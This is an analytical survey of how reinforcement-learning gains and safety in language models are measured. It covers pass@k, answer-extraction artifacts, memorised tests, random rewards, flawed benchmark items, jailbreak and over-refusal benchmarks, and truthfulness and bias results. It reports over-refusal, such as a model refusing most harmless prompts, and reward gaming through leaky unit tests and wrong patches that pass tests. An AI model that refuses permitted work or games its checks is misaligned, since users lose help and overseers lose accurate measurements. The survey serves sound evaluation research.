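Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the trained models solved more problems with one attempt each (pass@1), but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. The same pattern appeared on coding problems. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models' reasoning was already fairly probable under the base models, and concluded that this training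 narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

Some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Someone who picked 1,024 numbers at random between 0 and 999 would have a 64% chance of hitting a given AIME answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one response with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. The coding results are more convincing because a program has to pass every test, which is hardly possible by guessing.

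This narrowing can also happen without reinforcement learning. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 100 passes through the data. Its accuracy with one guess kept rising, but the share of problems it solved within 100 guesses peaked in the first few passes and then fell sharply.

Other results suggest the opposite. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base model directly with verifiable mathematics rewards and found that pass@32 on AIME rose along with pass@1. They interpreted this as a sign that the model had gone beyond its initial capabilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method finds problems at the edge of what the model can solve, adds teacher guidance on those problems, then applies reinforcement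 learning.

Neither result refutes Yue and colleagues. Thirty-two attempts may be too few for the base model to overtake the trained one. The curriculum method adds outside help, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger teacher can widen a model's range. The evidence so far suggests that ordinary training with verifiable rewards mostly makes answers the model could already produce more likely, at least at the scale of these academic experiments, and that adding new material can do more. None of these studies used a learned reward.

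This dispute is a reason to report pass@k as well as pass@1 when comparing two training schedules, because two policies with the same pass@1 can differ in how many problems they solve when given several attempts.

### Gains that are only format

A grading program has to find an answer before it can check it. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from a question about a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model put B in a box instead. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes gives the base model no credit.

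Lyu measured how much answer extraction affects scores by scoring the same stored outputs twice, once with extractors copied from public code and once with an extractor that accepts an answer either in a box or in a plain statement. The main result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each with a base model and a version trained with verifiable mathematics rewards. On three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain from training was 22.5 points with the public extractors but 4.0 points with the more flexible one, so format accounted for 82% of the reported gain.

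This result does not seem to be an artifact of Lyu's own extractor. When language models read the responses instead, without seeing the answer key or knowing which model wrote each one, the figure was still 77%. Explicitly asking for a boxed answer in the prompt lowered the original figure only to 79%.

But format contributed almost nothing on MATH-500 and GSM8K, where both the base and the trained models already boxed nearly all their answers, or for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe. Lyu also chose to score multiple-choice tests with box-reading extractors, which the tests' developers don't use for them, so 82% isn't an estimate of how far published scores are wrong.

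Extractors also make mistakes on mathematics even when the answer is in the right place. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were exactly equivalent to the answer key. They also cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. If training makes a policy write "1/2" where it used to write "0.5", its score under a strict checker may change even though its ability has not.

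A related mistake is to underrate the base model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base-model scores in seven reinforcement-learning papers with official scores and argued that part of the reported improvement came from this error. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that wrapping the questions in the official chat template sharply lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to the score it got without the template.

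Developers who store every response can check for this fault by rescoring both policies with a second answer extractor, which needs only an ordinary processor. If the gap between the policies' scores shrinks a lot, much of the original gap came from differences in answer format.

### Memorised tests and random rewards

Wu and colleagues tested whether models had memorised MATH-500 problems by giving them the first 60% of each one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining 40% word for word for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6% without seeing the full question. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems published after the Qwen model's release, Qwen completed none and answered 2.0% correctly.

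The same check gives different results for the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Given 60% of the text, the Qwen model completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 problems. Given 80%, it completed 17% of the 2025 problems, but Llama also completed 10% because so little text was left to fill in. A completion rate is therefore only meaningful when compared with the rate for a model that is unlikely to have memorised the test.

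In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Rewarding the model for matching common wrong answers raised the score by 24.1 points. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from such rewards or got worse. Memorisation is one proposed explanation for the Qwen model's gains. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the training data of all the models, the rewards that did not use correct answers changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

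Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often writes Python code while reasoning, although it can't run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, whichever spurious reward they used.

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards favour code because clipping amplifies behaviours that were already likely. Suppose the importance ratio is clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2. A token with probability 0.9 can't rise above 1, so its ratio never exceeds 1.11 and never reaches the upper limit. A token with probability 0.1 reaches that limit at 0.12. The lower limit stops both after a 20% fall. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping limits the rise of rare tokens, so common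 behaviours become more common.

This effect depends on how off-policy the training is. If training makes only one update per fresh batch, the importance ratio stays at about 1, so nothing is clipped.

Wu and colleagues favoured memorisation as the explanation and tested it with RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic problems that no model can have seen. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, correct rewards steadily raised its accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and inverted rewards quickly made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B but none in Llama or OLMo.

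The effect of random rewards isn't settled. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting experiments, including one group's finding that random rewards don't consistently help and can do harm. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. When a general instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens, held-out accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The prompts contained no real problems, so the model could not have rehearsed memorised solutions to them during training. It probably got better at using skills it already had, or at giving answers in the requested form.

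A gain from random rewards therefore shows that a model can score higher without learning anything from the reward, but not why. A random-reward run is still a valuable control. Ettinger and colleagues ran one on the Olmo 3 base model after removing test questions from its training data, and scores on every benchmark stayed flat or fell. They took this as evidence that the removal had worked, but it is fairly weak evidence, because some models don't respond to random rewards whether or not they have seen the test. The result is much better evidence that Olmo 3's gains with correct rewards depended on the rewards being correct.

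### Flawed items

Some test items have a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a faulty grader. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain a serious error. Gupta and Joshi reported that 11% of the reference solutions in the original HumanEval were wrong.

Faulty tests can reject correct solutions, as they did in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that ask a model to fix real bugs in open-source software. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those audited had such tests, according to the research institute Epoch AI (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer measured coding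 ability well.

The tests also accept some incorrect patches. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which an automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, and for 18.4% when it had only one attempt.

A test item that rejects every correct answer lowers both policies' scores equally and mostly wastes computing time, but an item that accepts wrong answers can favour whichever policy has learned to exploit it. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training against leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while held-out accuracy moved by only 0.20.

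Flawed items show up as problems that every strong model fails, or that a weak model solves more often than a strong one. Reading those items is the only reliable way to confirm the fault, because stricter tests can be wrong too. Researchers inspected programs that passed the original tests of MBPP, another Python benchmark, but failed an extended set, and found that only about half were incorrect.

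### Using an exhausted test

Frontier models reached near-maximum scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 some time ago. In 2025 Balunovic and colleagues recorded 95.0% for GPT-5 on AIME 2025, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human entrants, and 92.5% for Grok 4 on HMMT, compared with 66.8%. QbitAI, a technology news outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a private set of research-level problems.

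Even mid-sized open models score close to the maximum on some of the other tests. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scored 91.5% on HumanEval+ and 93.8% on IFEval, and Qwen 3 32B scored 90.2% on version 3 of LiveCodeBench. IFBench left more room for improvement. None of the ten models that Ettinger and colleagues compared scored above 68.1% on it, though none was a frontier model.

Research on training methods mostly uses much smaller models, for which an old test can still be informative. Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on worked solutions with three different schedules, each lasting 640 updates. The scores were close on MATH-500 (95.1%, 94.9% and 92.9%) but much further apart on AIME 2024 (66.0%, 61.7% and 48.0%). These runs used no reward, but the choice of test matters in the same way for reinforcement learning.

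A test can also be too hard to show that training has made a model worse. The InternLM2.5-20B base model scored 1.7% on AIME 2024, so its score could hardly have fallen even if training had damaged its mathematical ability. It scored 53.7% on MATH-500, where the score could clearly rise or fall. Developers should test the starting model first and choose tests on which it scores somewhere in the middle.

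Old tests are more likely to have leaked into pretraining data. Leakage can bias a comparison between two policies even when they start from the same base model and have memorised the same items, because one training method may bring out memorised answers more than the other. Shao and colleagues' account implies that clipping helps to bring them out. Asynchronous runs train on older answers, which push importance ratios further from 1 and so make clipping more frequent. If the account is right, a synchronous and an asynchronous run could score differently on a leaked test without differing in mathematical skill. Repeating the comparison on newly generated problems, or on a model from another family, would show whether that had happened.

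## Safety tests: harmful help and needless refusal

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Developers therefore need to measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones (over-refusal). Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with another open model, K2-V2 70B Instruct, on the WildJailbreak test. K2-V2 refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts but also 94.3% of the harmless ones.

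Safety training can easily make a model refuse too much. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained base models further on safety and general examples, without any reward. When all the prompts were unsafe, no harmful requests succeeded, but over-refusal rose sharply and general ability fell. A mixture with 25% unsafe prompts gave the best balance.

Averaging results on harmful and harmless requests into one safety score can hide needless refusal. The Olmo 3 developers average six safety tests, but only XSTest and half of the WildJailbreak score penalise needless refusal. A model that refused everything would average about 82 out of 100, while the best version of Olmo 3 Think 7B averages 70.7. K2-V2 averages 88.5, more than any of the seven models listed beside it.

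Reinforcement learning can also make a model refuse more of both harmful and harmless prompts, as it did with Olmo 3's mix of automatic checks and judge scores. After 750 steps, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think refused 25.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and 0.3% of its harmless ones. The version trained for 2,300 steps refused 71.7% of the harmful prompts and 7.7% of the harmless ones. Most users would probably accept that tradeoff, but testing only harmful prompts would have missed the rise in needless refusals.

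### What the tests contain

Some of these tests use plain requests, and others use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

| Test | Prompts | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 320 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, harassment and copyright infringement | A classifier labels each answer harmful or not |
| StrongREJECT | Forbidden requests, either plain or combined with one of 37 jailbreak techniques | A small model rates each answer from 1 to 5 |
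| SORRY-Bench | 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories | A 7-billion-parameter judge decides whether the answer fulfils the request |
| AILuminate | 1,200 public prompts covering 12 hazards, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm | A classifier labels each answer, and a grade compares the unsafe rate with that of reference models |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 disguised harmful requests and a smaller set of harmless prompts in a similar style | A classifier labels each answer a refusal or not |
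| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful prompts | A classifier labels each answer a refusal or not |
| OR-Bench | A much larger, automatically written collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with a smaller harmful set | A judge labels each answer a refusal or not |

The harmless prompts in XSTest include words with two meanings, figurative language and questions about historical events. A model that reacts to the word "kill", for example, might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest also includes harmful prompts. A model that refuses everything gets 44% of all the prompts right and one that answers everything gets 56%, so developers should report results for harmless and harmful prompts separately.

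*WildGuard* (2024) introduced the classifier that grades most of Olmo 3's safety tests. The classifier separately judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether a response is a refusal. The Olmo 3 developers use the response harm label for HarmBench and the refusal label for WildJailbreak and XSTest. The choice of label matters when a model neither refuses nor helps. For instance, if the model answers a harmless version of the question, its response passes under the harm label but fails under the refusal label.

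### Calculating the unsafe rate

The unsafe rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that a stated judge finds to give real assistance. For $n$ harmful prompts with $K$ sampled answers each, it is:

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(x_i, y_{ik})$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_{ik}$ is one of the answers to it, and $h$ is 1 if the judge finds real assistance and 0 if it doesn't. The unsafe rate depends on the judge, the prompts and the decoding settings, so it is hard to interpret unless they are reported.

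Models that reason before answering are harder to score because their reasoning can contain harmful instructions even when the final answer is a refusal. Users can usually see this reasoning in open models. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) therefore had a judge model grade the reasoning and the final answer separately. They report the share of final answers that are unsafe and the share of responses in which either part is unsafe.

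They tested this on Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without visible reasoning using the same weights. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, switching reasoning on raised the unsafe rate by 9.2 percentage points when only final answers were counted, and by 13.4 points when unsafe content in either the reasoning or the answer counted. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the increases were 1.7 and 5.2 points. The 1.7-point increase could plausibly be chance (p = 0.0535), but the 5.2-point increase could not, so testing only final answers would not have clearly shown whether reasoning made the larger model less safe.

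In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found the same pattern with different prompts and a reward model as the judge. Qwen3-8B's safety score on requests involving deception fell from 0.90 to 0.71 when it reasoned first. They also found that another reasoning model's full responses were much less safe than its final answers.

Having the judge grade a whole response at once is not a reliable substitute for grading its parts separately. Latif and colleagues tried both on 1,600 responses from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. In 41 cases, the judge labelled the final answer unsafe when shown only that answer, but labelled the complete response safe.

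Reasoning models also sometimes reach their length limit before giving a final answer. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 765 of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts, and 140 of those answers were unsafe, a rate of 18.3%. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, and counting them as unsafe would raise it to 47.9%. A missing answer isn't a refusal, and the model might well complete it with a higher limit. A report should therefore state the share of prompts that received a final answer.

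The audit scored commercial models more leniently, counting their empty and blocked outputs as safe. These made up 17.6% of GPT-5.5's AILuminate results. Leaving them out raises the model's unsafe rate from 2.5% to 3.0%, which doesn't change its standing relative to the small open models.

A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. When Latif and colleagues made sampling from an Olmo 3 model extremely random, its output degenerated, so SORRY-Bench's own judge counted none of the harmful requests as fulfilled.

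### How far a single score can be trusted

The choice of judge can reverse a safety ranking. Latif and colleagues' main judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 5.7% of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's answers to SORRY-Bench unsafe, compared with 3.4% to 5.5% for three commercial models. SORRY-Bench's own judge classified 13.1% of the Qwen model's answers as fulfilling the request, compared with 17.0% to 23.2% for the commercial models. The Qwen model therefore ranked as the least safe of the four under the first judge and the safest under the second. The two judges apply different thresholds, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

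The wording of a request affects results even more. SORRY-Bench restates its requests in 20 ways, and the most effective one raised the small Qwen model's fulfilment rate from 13.1% to 91.5%. Some other restatements are hard for a model to understand, so a low rate on those may only mean that it misunderstood the request.

Results can also vary between evaluations with the same settings. Latif and colleagues ran the fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B twice with the same greedy setting, and it scored 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench. The variation was larger for VibeThinker-3B, which they trained with GRPO using a judge model's safety grades as the reward. In two greedy evaluations on 200 prompts, the trained model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher than the original model's in one and 5.5 points lower in the other. With eight sampled answers per prompt, the rates barely differed, at 15.2%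 and 15.4%.

That training run had a higher average training reward than the two other methods in the study, one of which did lower the unsafe rate in the final test. But during training, the model had a system prompt instructing it to refuse harmful requests, and the final test left that prompt out. The test also used different prompts and decoding settings, so the missing instruction may not be the only reason for the gap between the training reward and the test result. Developers can't rely on users of an open model to add such an instruction, so they should test without it.

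### Olmo 3 at each stage of training

Olmo 3 is useful for studying safety during training because its developers released the model after each stage. Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions with one greedy answer per prompt. Their main judge graded only the final answers, so the results for Think do not measure harmful content in its reasoning.

| Version | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench, fulfilled (its own judge) |
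|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning brought most of the improvement over the base model. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches and on both tests.

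The effect of the last stage is less clear. Instruct's SORRY-Bench rate ended at 3.9%, an apparent rise from 3.0%, but the fine-tuned version also scored 3.9% in its second run, so the rise is not evidence of harm. The AILuminate rate roughly doubled from 4.8% to 9.8%, far more than the 0.6-point difference between the two runs on that test. Instruct probably became less safe after fine-tuning, and most of the decline had happened by the end of DPO.

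For Think, reinforcement learning reversed all of the rise on SORRY-Bench but only part of it on AILuminate. Compared with the fine-tuned version, the final model is 1.3 points better on SORRY-Bench and 1.5 points worse on AILuminate. The training combined two kinds of reward, so the result can't be credited to either one.

The final Think model gave more unsafe answers than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. Reasoning may contribute to this gap, but the two models also had different training data and objectives.

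### Why the developers' own average rises

The Olmo 3 developers' safety average for Think rises at every stage, from 65.8 to 67.7 to 70.7 (higher is better). By this measure, DPO made the model safer, whereas Latif and colleagues found the opposite.

Over-refusal items are an obvious suspect, because a model that becomes more willing to answer gains points on them. They can be removed by averaging only the five scores for harmful requests:

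| Average | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all six tests | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think, harmful requests only | 53.1 | 55.8 | 60.7 |
| Instruct, all six tests | 89.5 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
| Instruct, harmful requests only | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.6 |

Removing these items makes the rise steeper for Think, so they explain none of the disagreement there. They do explain Instruct's apparent gain from DPO. The share of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that Instruct answered rose from 88.1% to 96.4%, which more than offset weaker refusals elsewhere. On harmful requests alone, the developers' own figures show that Instruct became less safe after fine-tuning, as Latif and colleagues found.

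The choice of judge explains much of the difference in the size of the reported rates, but probably not the disagreement over whether DPO made Think better or worse. On SORRY-Bench, Think scored worse after DPO under both of Latif and colleagues' judges, although the rates were about four times as high under one as under the other. The distinction between refusal and harm doesn't explain the disagreement either, because Think improved after DPO on both WildJailbreak, which the developers grade by refusals, and HarmBench, which they grade by harm. A difference between judges could still be the cause, since nobody has published WildGuard's labels for the answers that Latif and colleagues collected.

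The prompts differ more, because four of the developers' five sets of harmful requests are adversarial, most of them using jailbreaks, while Latif and colleagues used SORRY-Bench's original wording for this comparison. Think's fine-tuning data also included about 41,000 examples from WildJailbreak's training set and 38,000 from WildGuard's, so the developers' tests are closer to its training data. On StrongREJECT, which the developers kept out of their decisions, Think's score rose only from 74.8 to 75.5 after DPO, but then rose to 79.0 after reinforcement learning, so the gain from reinforcement learning holds up on an unseen test.

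Decoding is another possible cause. The developers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and warn that their thinking models degenerate quickly at low temperatures. Latif and colleagues used greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero, and tested the effect of temperature only on the fine-tuned Instruct model.

The disagreement over Think therefore most likely comes from the prompts, the decoding or both. Running both sets of prompts at the same temperature, then grading the stored answers with both judges, would separate these causes.

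### Do verifiable rewards erode safety?

Fine-tuning a model on harmless tasks can weaken its refusals, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does the same. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) make the main case that it doesn't. They compared six models trained on mathematics or code with the same models before that training, using 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets. One judge gave each answer a harm score from 0 to 4, and HarmBench's classifier labelled it harmful or not.

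On average, training with verifiable rewards lowered the harm score by 0.02 and the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points. Two models fine-tuned on worked reasoning without a reward became much more harmful, with the score rising by 0.83 and the share by 24.8 percentage points. Cho and colleagues concluded that verifiable rewards can improve reasoning while maintaining or improving safety.

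The separate results support a more cautious conclusion. Pooling the five datasets gives these shares of harmful answers:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifiable, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Verifiable, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
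| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most of the prompts before training. Results worsened in the other four comparisons, by 0.6 to 4.0 points. Some of these changes are small enough to be noise. The rise in the 32-billion-parameter model probably isn't, since its share of harmful answers on the largest dataset rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, with standard errors of about one point. The improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B also depends on the judge. On the same dataset, the REINFORCE++ version's share of harmful answers fell from 62.6% to 38.0%, but its harm score fell only from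 2.90 to 2.76.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Suppose that a model can respond to a prompt in several ways, and that each way has a chance $g$ of being correct and a chance $s$ of being safe. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy reweights the reference model's probabilities by $w = e^{g/\beta}$. The change in the chance of a safe answer is then at most:

$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

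If correctness and safety are unrelated, their covariance is zero and safety stays the same. Shifting probability from a wrong solution to an equally safe correct one does not change safety.

The formula's weakness is that it treats each prompt separately. A harmful request that never appears in training earns no reward, so the formula predicts no change in how the model answers it. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves its mathematics can also change its refusals. The experiments measure this spillover, which the theory doesn't describe.

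Cho and colleagues prove a second limit on the change in safety for cases where correctness and safety are related, but it's often too loose to be useful. With the small values of $\beta$ they used (0.001 or less), the best policy puts almost all its probability on the responses most likely to be correct. If the reference model gave those responses a total probability of $p$, the limit is about $\sqrt{1/p - 1}$. For $p = 0.8$, that is 0.5, or 50 percentage points. For any $p$ below one half, the limit exceeds 1, which is already the largest change possible.

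Many reasoning models are less safe than ordinary chat models of the same size. Jia and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.35 for safety on requests involving deception, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.91. But DeepSeek made the distilled model by fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning, so the comparison is better evidence about that method than about verifiable rewards. Jia and colleagues then trained the distilled model with a reward for safe responses, which improved both its safety and its mathematics. Reinforcement learning can evidently strengthen refusals when the reward accounts for them.

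Zhao and colleagues tested how leaving safety prompts out of reinforcement learning affects a model's safety. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using either a balanced mixture of safety and general prompts or general prompts alone. The model trained only on general prompts scored 13.2 points lower on safety than the one trained on the mixture. When the model had first gone through their safety mid-training, the gap was 1.4 points. Both gaps compare finished models, so part of the 13.2 points may reflect safety gained from the safety prompts, and the rest may reflect safety lost by training on general prompts alone. The reward was for general-task performance and may not have been purely verifiable.

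The Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model offer another comparison. Latif and colleagues found these unsafe rates:

| Training task | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Precise instructions | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| General chat | 55.7% | 59.3% |

After training on the three tasks with verifiable rewards, models helped with harmful requests at rates near or below the base model's. The rate was highest after training on general chat, where a judge model has to supply the reward, probably because rewarding helpfulness also encourages help with harmful requests unless the judge penalises it. However, the training data differed between runs, and base models rarely refuse requests, so training could not reduce refusals much.

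The evidence suggests that training with verifiable rewards for mathematics or code does little damage to safety in short academic runs, and much less than fine-tuning on long worked solutions. Models that already refuse most harmful requests seem to lose a few points on safety tests, and adding safety prompts to the training mixture is a sensible precaution. Cho and colleagues report no over-refusal test, so it is unclear whether their trained models also became more willing to answer harmless questions.

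### Safety scores and general capability

Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so a better score may reflect a more capable model instead of a safer one. Latif and colleagues cite the paper for the related warning that gains on safety benchmarks don't necessarily bring broader safety.

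More recent results only partly fit the pattern. Without visible reasoning, the unsafe rate of Qwen3 models fell from 47.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 31.7% at 1.7 billion and 16.4% at 4 billion, then rose slightly to 18.3% at 8 billion. But switching on reasoning, which is meant to make the models better at hard problems, raised the rate at every size. In Zhao and colleagues' figures for three Qwen3 base models, the average score on general tasks rose with size, from 29.8 to 47.6 to 70.3, while the success rate of harmful requests rose from 30.4% to 34.1% and then fell to 25.4%.

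Some safety scores get worse as capability improves. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that could help someone build weapons or mount attacks, and the Olmo 3 developers count each wrong answer as safe. Think 7B's score fell from 46.4 after fine-tuning to 42.7 after reinforcement learning, and the final 32-billion-parameter version scored 34.8. Think 7B's scores on HarmBench and StrongREJECT rose over the same stages, so it had become better at refusing harmful requests while answering more of the WMDP questions correctly.

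## Truthfulness, bias and reward gaming

RLHF rewards answers that evaluators approve of, and evaluators sometimes approve of answers that are false, flattering or unfair. The reward model adds its own errors because it only predicts their approval. A policy can earn more reward by exploiting either weakness, so a benchmark suite needs tests that don't depend on anyone's approval.

### An early study of five areas

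In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested whether training on general human preferences makes a model more trustworthy. They used three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, all small and old by current standards. The preference data consisted of about 100,000 prompts from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

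The researchers fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers, then trained the resulting model with PPO in one run and DPO in another. PPO used a 6-billion-parameter reward model that agreed with 69% of held-out human choices, while DPO trained directly on the preference pairs.

| Area | Task | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 sentences that tend to draw out offensive text | No clear change | Fine-tuning raised it slightly, then PPO or DPO lowered it |
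| Stereotypes | Agree or disagree with 1,152 biased statements about 24 demographic groups | Agreement rose by 150% | Fine-tuning |
| Machine ethics | Say whether 983 morally wrong actions are wrong | Missed wrongs fell by 31% | Both stages |
| Truthfulness | Repeat the correct option for 817 TruthfulQA questions | Accuracy fell by 25% | Fine-tuning |
| Privacy | Withhold personal details described as private (1,800 prompts) | Leaks rose by 12% | PPO or DPO |

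These percentages are relative, so a 25% fall in accuracy lowers a score of 40% to 30%. On the ethics test, the models missed 56.8% of the wrong actions before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO.

Fine-tuning caused most of the loss of truthfulness and most of the rise in stereotyping, so those two results are weak evidence against learned rewards. The privacy leaks are stronger evidence because they came mainly from PPO and DPO. Li and colleagues suggest that preferences for helpful answers taught the models to comply with the latest request, even when that meant revealing a phone number they had just been told to protect.

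The toxicity result is also consistent with the training data at each stage. About 5.7% of the chosen answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the chosen answers taught the models some offensive language, and learning from the comparisons then made their answers milder again.

The ethics gain could come partly from models becoming more agreeable, which is how Li and colleagues explain the rise in stereotyping. "Yes" was always the right answer on the ethics test and always the biased answer on the stereotype test, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score on the first and the worst possible score on the second. Adding harmless actions, for which the right answer is no, to the ethics test would show how much of the gain comes from agreeableness.

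The answer format may also have affected the truthfulness score, because the model had to repeat the correct option in words. Even before training, the smallest model failed to repeat any option on 8.2% of the questions. In one example, a model gave the number of the correct option followed by the text of a wrong one. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the options avoids this problem.

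### Bias and admitted ignorance in newer models

Newer models show some of the same faults. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared open reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary instruction-tuned models. One group had been trained with GRPO on rewards for good reasoning, such as a correct final answer, but not on human preferences.

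| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% | 14.4% |
| Stereotyped answers, instructions encouraging bias in general | 1.8% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% | 31.4% |
| Accuracy of moral judgements | 59.1% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Refusal to make a moral judgement | 0.5% | 32.0% | 15.8% |
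| Refusal to answer questions about events after training | 24.5% | 8.2% | 16.7% |

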